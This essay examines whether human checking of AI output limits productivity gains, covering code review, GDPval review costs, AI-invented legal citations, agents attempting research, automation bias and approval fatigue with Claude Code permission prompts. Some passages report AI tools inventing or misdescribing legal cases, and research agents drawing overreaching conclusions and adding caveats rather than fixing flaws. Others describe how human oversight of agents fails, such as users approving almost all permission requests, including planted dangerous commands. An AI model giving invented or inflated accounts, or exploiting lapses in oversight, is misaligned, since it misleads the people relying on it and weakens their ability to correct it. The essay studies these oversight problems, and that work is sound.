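Chen and Stratton conclude that code review became the bottleneck after companies adopted agents. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, reported in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, 85% said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab sells tools for those later stages, and its report also lists compliance, security scanning and deployment as places where work gets stuck.

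Others reply that writing code never limited software output much. Programmers also have to find out what users need, agree on a design, test the software and coordinate with other teams. If writing code takes 30% of their time and AI doubles their speed at it, they save 15% of their time, so output can rise by at most 18%, even if reviewing the AI's code takes no time. If writing code also took no time, output could rise by only 43%.

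In its account of the January edition, Jellyfish gave several reasons of this kind for the missing gains. Companies often use AI for low-risk work, such as old bugs and maintenance, and engineers may use the time they save to test more or tidy up existing code. This work can be valuable without appearing as a new feature. Jellyfish also suggested that it was too early to see the effect on finished products. That explanation looks weaker now, since completed work was still flat in data through March 2026.

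Automatic checks can hold work up too. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes an analysis by CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams. Across 28 million of these runs, activity rose by 59%, so teams were starting much more work. But at the median team, activity on the main branch fell by 7%, meaning less work was reaching the official version of the project. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

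The GitHub data also give a reason to doubt that review explains most of the gap. Demirer and colleagues counted only commits on projects' main branches, which had already received any required approval. Those commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Slow reviews can't explain that difference, because they would delay code before it reached the main branch. Better explanations are decisions about what to release and when, releases that contain more changes, and commits of little value.

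Review seems to matter more inside companies, where Chen and Stratton measured the added review work. No study has worked out how much of the lost gain is due to review, but Chen and Stratton's figures allow a rough guess. Suppose engineers spent 30% of the week writing code and 10% reviewing it before they had agents. Writing 23% more pull requests by hand would have taken another 6.9% of the week, so AI saved them roughly that much time.

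Review comments rose by about 66%, because there were 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each. If review time rose in proportion, it would take up another 6.6% of the week, which is nearly all the time saved. But AI tools wrote 23.3% of the comments by March 2026. If only the comments written by people took engineers' time, the additional review would take 2.7% of the week, or about 40% of the time saved.

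On these assumptions, review could account for anywhere from under half to nearly all of the lost gain. It is probably the largest cause at companies that use agents, because when coding is a small part of the job, even a modest increase in review can use up the time saved on coding. But if reviewers eventually approved the additional pull requests, review alone doesn't explain why companies completed no more tasks. Some of those pull requests may have corrected earlier AI-written changes or made small improvements that nobody had listed as a task.

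A senior engineer told Chen and Stratton that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time, and that it moves elsewhere when coding gets faster, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. If so, faster review would help only until another stage became the slowest. The elasticity estimate suggests a looser version, in which several stages limit output at once and speeding up any one of them helps a little.

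### Could AI do the reviewing?

By March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used AI for some code review, but people still did most of it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers altogether. It cites, among other evidence, the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But those scores measure only whether code passes tests, and maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed. They also measure how well an AI writes code, not how well it finds problems in code that looks right, which is what a reviewer has to do.

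The GitHub study's researchers are more cautious. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that they expect AI to ease the later bottlenecks as it improves. In their model, the gain depends on how much human review each piece of AI output needs. Halving the review needed at one stage raises the amount of work people there can handle, but only AI that needs no review removes the limit at that stage. People would still limit output at any later stage that needed them.

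Companies can also change who has to approve what. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* reports executives' claims that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive in a year, while the companies around them struggle to use the work.

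These claims need a large discount, because the developers in METR's trial greatly overestimated their own gains. But very small teams are a likely place for large gains, since they wait on fewer colleagues and need fewer people to approve each change. The one person supervising Bun's translation could approve the work himself and had tests that covered nearly everything. A company that copied the arrangement without such tests would finish more software, but more of its mistakes would reach users.

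## Which work costs as much to check as to do?

Software is easier to check than most professional work because programs can do part of the checking. A person usually has to check a legal brief, a financial report or a research paper. If checking the work takes as long as writing it, even a fairly good AI saves no time.

The most detailed measurements come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts write tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's results with a human expert's, without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, which would cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a result took 109 minutes and would cost $86, so checking cost about a quarter as much as doing the work.

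If the expert tries the AI up to n times and then does the task personally, the average cost is

(M + R)(1 − (1 − w)^n)/w + (1 − w)^n H.

M is the cost of the AI's attempt, R the cost of a review, H the cost of the expert's own work, and w the share of attempts that reviewers rated better than the human's. With one try or unlimited tries, this reduces to the two earlier cost formulas. The savings that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated imply roughly these costs per task, compared with $361 for the expert alone:

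| Model | Win rate | Try once, then the expert | Retry until a result is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $400 | $680 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $340 | $295 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $320 | $245 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $305 | $220 |

GPT-4o loses money because its win rate is below the break-even success rate of about 24%. Each GPT-5 attempt costs about 76 cents, so nearly all the expense is the review. GPT-5 would be 474 times cheaper than the expert without reviews, but with one try and a review it is only 1.18 times cheaper. The last column is probably too optimistic because it treats repeated attempts as independent.

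### Is 109 minutes the right figure?

The review time is how long graders took to compare results for a task they had not seen before. They had to read the request, the reference files and the human's version as well as the AI's. A manager who had set the task would already know most of this and might finish sooner. But the graders had nothing to lose if they missed an error, and the human's version may have helped them notice what the AI had left out, so someone who has to sign the work might need longer.

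Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time people spend reviewing each other's work. If a supervisor would spend the same $86 reviewing the expert's version, trying GPT-5 once saves about 20% instead of 15%. They add that an expert who sees a poor result can improve the instructions, so later attempts should succeed more often and take less time to review.

A win rate is also a strict measure of success, because a result can be worse than an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated the results on which GPT-5 lost, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic and the rest acceptable or better. By that standard, roughly 82% of GPT-5's results were usable, and trying GPT-5 once would cost about $150 a task, less than half the expert's cost.

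Catastrophic results, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, were about 3% of the losses, or one in 55 of all results. The savings estimate leaves out the cost of any that reviewers miss. If reviewers missed one in five and each miss cost $15,000, that would cancel the whole $55 that GPT-5 saves with one try.

Later models match or beat the experts more often. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, reports in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* that GPT-5.2 did so 72% of the time. He estimates that trying it on every task would save three hours on a seven-hour job. His estimate allows an hour for checking, and his figures imply about another hour for prompting and waiting. If checking takes the measured 109 minutes instead, the saving falls to a little over two hours.

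In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal benchmark of longer assignments. But a higher success rate doesn't shorten the review. If every result still needs an $86 review, even an AI that always succeeded would only cut the cost of GDPval's tasks to about a quarter.

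### What makes a check expensive?

Tasks also differ widely from the average, partly because some lack an agreed standard. GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among scientific reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. When experts disagree this much, a second review may add a different opinion without settling whether the work is good.

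Checking also takes a lot of work when the reviewer has to gather the evidence again. Suppose a banker asks an AI to summarise 2,000 files about a company that a client wants to buy. OpenAI's *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra*, a promotional page, describes software that links each answer to the passage behind it. If the summary gives the date when the largest customer's contract ends, the banker can open the passage and check it in seconds. But if it says that no contract lets a customer leave when the company is sold, there is no passage to open, so somebody has to search the contracts again. Hebbia found that 99.5% of the cited excerpts in its tests were relevant, but this doesn't show how often the AI missed something in the other files.

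Some results can't be checked until much later. A shop that uses AI in June to forecast its winter coat sales won't know how accurate the forecast was until spring. A reviewer can check the arithmetic and the past sales figures, but has to make much the same judgement about the coming winter as the forecaster did. Even the final sales are weak evidence of how sound the forecast was, because an unusually mild winter can make a sensible forecast wrong. The shop would need many forecasts to estimate the AI's success rate, and by then it would probably be using a different model.

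Other work depends on knowledge that isn't written down. Suppose a bookkeeper records a $20,000 payment as a loan because the owner explained it over the phone. A reviewer can ask the bookkeeper and get an answer in a minute. An AI that never heard the call may have guessed, so the reviewer has to find the owner. In a milder test of this, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's task instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, so its review times may be too low for such work.

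The hardest errors to catch are those that look like good work. In the conference version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons graders gave for preferring one result to another. Broken formatting counted against GPT-5 in about 5% of its results, and factual errors in about 2%. Factual errors may be rarer, but graders may also have missed some of them, because a reviewer can see a broken slide at a glance and often has to go back to the source to find a wrong number.

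### What a lawyer has to check

Some errors in a legal brief take much less work to catch than others. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, describes court filings that cite cases invented by AI, misquote or misdescribe real ones, or rely on cases that a later court has overturned. To verify a brief, a lawyer therefore has to make the same checks as for a legal opinion and also confirm that the quotations are accurate and that each case is still good law.

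Suppose a brief that would take 12 hours to write cites 25 cases. Looking them all up takes 25 minutes at a minute each. Reading the relevant part of each takes another 15 minutes, which adds more than six hours, and searching for opposing cases takes three. The check takes nearly ten hours, so the AI would have to produce a usable brief about 80% of the time for checking its work to break even.

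Answers from specialist legal software still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools gave false or unsupported information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. If a brief relied on ten answers and errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad answer would be 84% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. These tools may have improved since.

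Courts increasingly find AI errors that lawyers and others have missed. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal technology company. In Canada, Law360 Canada counted seven decisions that flagged non-existent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

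These counts aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. They also mostly cover the errors that are easiest to prove. Of the 50 most recent entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 42 involved an invented case or document, and only one involved a misdescribed real case and nothing else. A judge who can't find a cited case knows something is wrong, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Misdescribed cases may therefore be much more common than the database suggests.

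The penalties vary widely. More than half of those 50 entries involved people representing themselves, and many received only a warning. But in April 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama imposed a $17,200 penalty on a lawyer for a filing with five invented cases and three false quotations, and referred the lawyer to the bar. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back to the trial court. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The database also lists two cases involving LexisNexis tools that ended in $2,500 penalties, so the problem isn't limited to general chatbots.

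At $120 an hour, a one-minute search for a case costs $2, so it is worth making if it has more than a one in 8,600 chance of preventing a $17,200 penalty like Alabama's. A 2026 court rule described by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That mainly covers the inexpensive part of the check, and a brief could comply while using real, accurately cited cases to support a bad argument.

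AI may make fewer of these mistakes in future. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, gives no credit on its main measure to work that contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK. But a lawyer filing a brief still needs to know whether that brief is one of the failures.

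### Research that runs but doesn't answer the question

Research can be even harder to check than a brief. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what an AI model for tables was given before.

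The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use, computers for experiments and internet access. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computers that kept crashing. People fixed one fault in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

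The failures came from decisions about what to test and what the results meant. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours. The tables agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for wouldn't work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. Both agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

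Each agent could also ask another AI to review its drafts. This reviewer never accepted one, and it found many of the flaws that the authors later named. But it listed the serious flaws beside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The rejections don't show that the reviewer could recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts on these two papers.

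The authors spent days grading the papers, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two. They could judge the answers so closely because they had already spent months on the same questions. Someone who asks an AI a new question has no such reviewer, and may have to do much of the research to find out whether the answer is right. Rejecting a paper usually takes less work than accepting it, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject it. As AI research improves, more of it will need the longer check that accepting a paper requires.

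Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected the design or the interpretation. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the agents were than a person with the same time.

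The researchers repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex software. This time the model found a suitable set of real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again failed to make a new contribution. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

### When only part of the work is checkable

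The agents' code worked, and each repository included a script that reproduced all the results. That made it easy to confirm that the numbers came from the experiments, but not that the experiments answered the question. Many data analyses have the same problem. Suppose a company wants to know whether a training course increased its staff's sales, and an AI finds that people who took the course sold 20% more than people who didn't. The code runs and the arithmetic is right, but keen salespeople may have been more likely to sign up, and no software test would reveal that.

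A task can still be worth giving to an AI when one part of it takes as long to check as to do. Suppose a person would need eight hours to prepare the data and write the code, and two hours to choose a method. If the AI does all of it, a reviewer might rerun the code in 15 minutes and spend two hours deciding whether the method is right. The whole check would take less than a quarter of the time the person would have needed to do the job.

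This is harder when the AI also has to choose the data. In one question from the AA-AnalystAgent benchmark, described by IBTimes UK, the AI has to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport from the programme's expenditure reports. A total based on the wrong line of a report may look reasonable. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts. A user could run the analysis several times and investigate any answers that differ, but this won't catch a mistake the AI makes every time.

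Another way to save checking time is to approve the method before the AI starts, just as an expert can check the statement of a theorem and leave the proof to Lean. That would suit the training course, where the main decision comes at the start. It would have helped less with the two research questions, where the original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents went wrong later, when early results were disappointing. A supervisor would have had to step in whenever an agent was about to drop an idea, which happened six times in 14 hours in the tables project.

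### Why is AI better at engineering than at research?

Kirgis and colleagues had earlier used a similar set-up with an older Claude model, which built and released an iPhone app without help. The app's release and the rejection of the two papers fit a wider pattern in which AI does much better on work with a clear test of success. METR suggested in August 2025 that this pattern could help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take people about an hour in tests, while developers working on real projects were slower with AI.

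The most common explanations are that checkable tasks can be scored automatically in training and that the work can be tested along the way. Neither is easy for a question such as whether an experiment is worth running. Kirgis and colleagues think an AI reviewer that reliably judged research would allow quick progress, because developers could use its scores in training.

They also point to weaknesses that better scoring alone might not fix. Current models are poor at judging whether they have succeeded, and they often fail to question the premise of a request. The agents lost track of instructions over several days and went over a page limit they had been given. They also seemed bad at estimating how much they could do in an hour, which may be because they learned from text about how long people take. The study's contributors disagree about the main cause. Some blame a lack of creativity,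 while others think the agents reasoned badly or became too attached to an early conclusion.

Two-thirds of the colleagues surveyed beforehand thought the software around the model might cause a failed run. The Codex result makes this less likely, but it was one run on one question, and the researchers spent less time adapting that software.

AI may also be getting better at research even while its papers are still rejected. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the authors. With extended reasoning, it reviewed the literature well enough to impress them and made a few minor findings that interested them. Neither version produced a publishable paper, so a pass-or-fail measure would show no difference between them. If the next models improve by a similar amount, they could suddenly become useful on some research questions,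 and forecasters would have little warning unless they also measured how good the failed papers were.

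## How well do people check AI output when they do it all day?

In the cost model, each check has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of missing an error. This describes software tests fairly well, since they run the same way every time. But a person's chance of missing an error depends on how long they have been checking, how often they find errors, how much they trust the AI and how much other work they have.

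Researchers mostly study the causes of missed errors separately. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even at the start of a shift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. People also look less closely when they are short of time or have a lot to check. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. A break can help someone who has watched a screen for an hour, but it won't help a doctor who trusts a computer too much.

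### When the AI's answer is wrong

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, and half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. The adjusted difference was 14 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

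The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better alone.

Another trial, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), did compare physicians with and without AI help. It asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with links to its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

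In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't vary the sources at random, so physicians may have seen support mainly where they already doubted themselves. But checking a citation is one of the easiest checks for professional work, and here it seems to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

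Programmers also miss errors that nothing draws attention to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six small Python tasks each. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a defect that the checks missed in the last two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

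They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone to fixing it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who used AI agents more often in their own work did no better than people who used them less.

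People were more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so the true difference may be much smaller, but one correct task may be enough to make a reviewer relax.

Automation bias long predates language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent about an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of error from aviation and similar work. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong.

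A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues had the most extreme results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. But there was no real AI, and the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

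Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and researchers counted only 12 cases of harm from adopting its wrong answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers couldn't distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. That suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

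One likely reason for the difference is how easily people can check the answer themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A pathologist can look at the tissue and form an opinion, whereas a programmer may need to think of an unusual input that makes the code fail. If so, automation bias should be worst on the work that is hardest to check.

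Time pressure may affect how bad the mistakes are more than how common they are. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Switches from right to wrong made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were hurried.

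### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators missed German submarines. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the sessions lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive enough to avoid mistakes.

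Mackworth found that people's performance clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines when people check for long periods. Tired reviewers may get worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, they may notice as much as before but need to be surer before objecting, or they may stop looking for minutes at a time. In the last two cases, they also reject fewer correct outputs. So if a reviewer objects less often over the months, the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have become less likely to object, and the number of objections alone doesn't show which.

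Making targets rarer causes people to miss a larger share of them, even when they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for dangerous objects. When they cut the share of bags containing one from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. A common explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner.

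Radiologists and airport security officers have the same problem. Among women screened for breast cancer in North America, three or four in every 1,000 have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The review also points out that an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas a signal in Mackworth's test vanished if nobody noticed it. A pull request stays available too, so baggage screening is a better comparison than radar watching for most checking of AI output.

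In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied the vigilance findings to automation in general. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People watch badly after half an hour in which little happens, and those who never do the work lose the skill they need to take over. She also asked how a person can judge which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than people.

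Bainbridge was writing about factories and aircraft, where operators have to react in real time. Her argument applies most strongly to people who supervise an AI agent while it works, because someone reviewing finished work can take an hour over a contract or run the code again. But her point that skills fade without use applies to any reviewer. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated all the code.

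### What do people do when an agent asks for permission?

Coding agents often ask the user to approve a command before they run it, so the check comes before any harm. But people have to answer the same question dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the answer is nearly always yes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval step switched off, and 62% of users have either switched it off at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do the most damage. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, called the problem approval fatigue.

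Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without examining them. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

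Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want a poor result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The people who had answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

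This check is slow as well as poor, because users have to answer so many requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 13.6% of those, they would have to answer about 7,400 requests to stop one dangerous command. At three seconds each, that would take about six hours.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts a job. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than catching errors. Still, people seem to pay more attention to a few questions about what they want than to many questions about how the computer should do it.

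Code review is slower and more careful, but its volume is growing too. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders ...*, describes a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 completed the survey. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up.

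Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review code that those agents wrote, which risks shared blind spots.

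Two-thirds of respondents said that pull requests had become larger, and half said that developers were opening at least 25% more of them. If a reviewer who used to handle ten changes an hour has to handle 25% more, each gets 4.8 minutes instead of six. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most companies in the survey probably can't tell whether faster reviews let more errors through.

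### An AI ten times better may leave half as many errors

Suppose an AI makes an error in 20% of its outputs and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so 2% of the outputs still contain one after review. A later version makes an error in only 2% of its outputs, but errors are now so rare that reviewers catch only half of them, which leaves an error in 1% of the outputs. The AI's error rate has fallen by 90%, but the error rate after review has fallen by only half.

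The table gives the results for 1,000 outputs when each check costs $10, as in the earlier worked example.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors left | Checking cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 180 | 20 | $56 |
| 5% | 50% | 25 | 25 | $400 |
| 2% | 90% | 18 | 2 | $556 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 | 10 | $1,000 |

The second row is worrying because an AI that makes a quarter as many errors produces worse results than the original if reviewers respond by catching only half of them. A better AI helps if people check as well as before, but it can do harm if their miss rate rises faster than the error rate falls.

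These catch rates are invented, and experiments have found drops of different sizes in real ones. In Wolfe's baggage search, the miss rate rose fourfold when targets became 50 times rarer. If people missed 5% of targets at first, they would miss 25 of the 500 targets in 1,000 bags. After the change, they would miss 20% of ten targets, or two. The higher miss rate cancelled some of the gain from having fewer targets, but not most of it.

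In the lung trial, the AI was wrong about 2% of the time, and the researchers counted harm in only a tenth of those errors. The programmers did far worse, missing 61% of hidden defects even though a third of their tasks contained one. How hard an error is to see may therefore matter more than how rare it is. This is a concern because the mistakes that remain as an AI improves are likely to be less obvious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that people checking AI agents missed small errors with large consequences.

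As errors become rarer, each one also costs more to find. Suppose a company spends $10,000 checking 1,000 outputs, 2% of which contain errors, and its reviewers catch half of them. Preventing those ten errors saves the company $40,000 overall if each would have cost $5,000, but loses it $5,000 if each would have cost $500. A company that isn't sure whether checking is worthwhile can end up with the worst arrangement, in which people spend a minute on each output and catch almost nothing, but everyone assumes that a person has checked it.

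### Which remedies work?

The oldest evidence is for breaks. Besides Mackworth's results, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Such breaks add about 10% to the time a check takes. Rotating reviewers should help for the same reason, although each new reviewer has to learn what the last one already knew, which takes a lot of time on a large software project. Breaks don't make errors more common, so there is no reason to expect them to fix the low-prevalence effect or automation bias.

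Planted errors can help people find rare targets, within limits. Airport software already adds images of weapons to some bags on the X-ray screen and tells the officer afterwards, and officers who miss too many get more training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

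In a later experiment the students looked for two letters, and the planted examples helped mainly with the letter that the researchers planted more often. A company that plants misnamed functions in AI-written code may therefore get reviewers who are good mainly at finding misnamed functions. Some earlier evidence is also less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

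The students had 20% more displays to search and took about 8% longer on those without a T. For AI output, someone also has to invent realistic errors and make sure none reaches a customer. Bainbridge objected that operators would stop trusting a system if managers faked its failures. That is less of a problem if the reviewers know about the planted errors and the aim is to make them trust the AI a little less.

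Planted errors can measure what people miss, as they can for AI reviewers, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes using them to test whether the people overseeing agents are still paying attention. But if reviewers catch about half of the planted errors, a company needs to plant about 100 to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, which takes nearly five months at one per working day.

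The evidence for second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second person reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't, and they warn that the cost could be prohibitive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Suppose a first reader catches ten of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs for $10,000. An equally accurate second reader, whose misses are independent of the first's, would catch five of the other ten for another $10,000, or $2,000 each. If both readers trust the AI too much, they will probably miss many of the same errors, and each additional catch will cost more.

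Checking a random sample saves money but stops few errors. A reviewer who examined one output in ten and caught 90% of the errors in that sample would stop only 9% of all errors. The sample is useful mainly for estimating how often the AI is wrong, and it has to be large to do that well. Two errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

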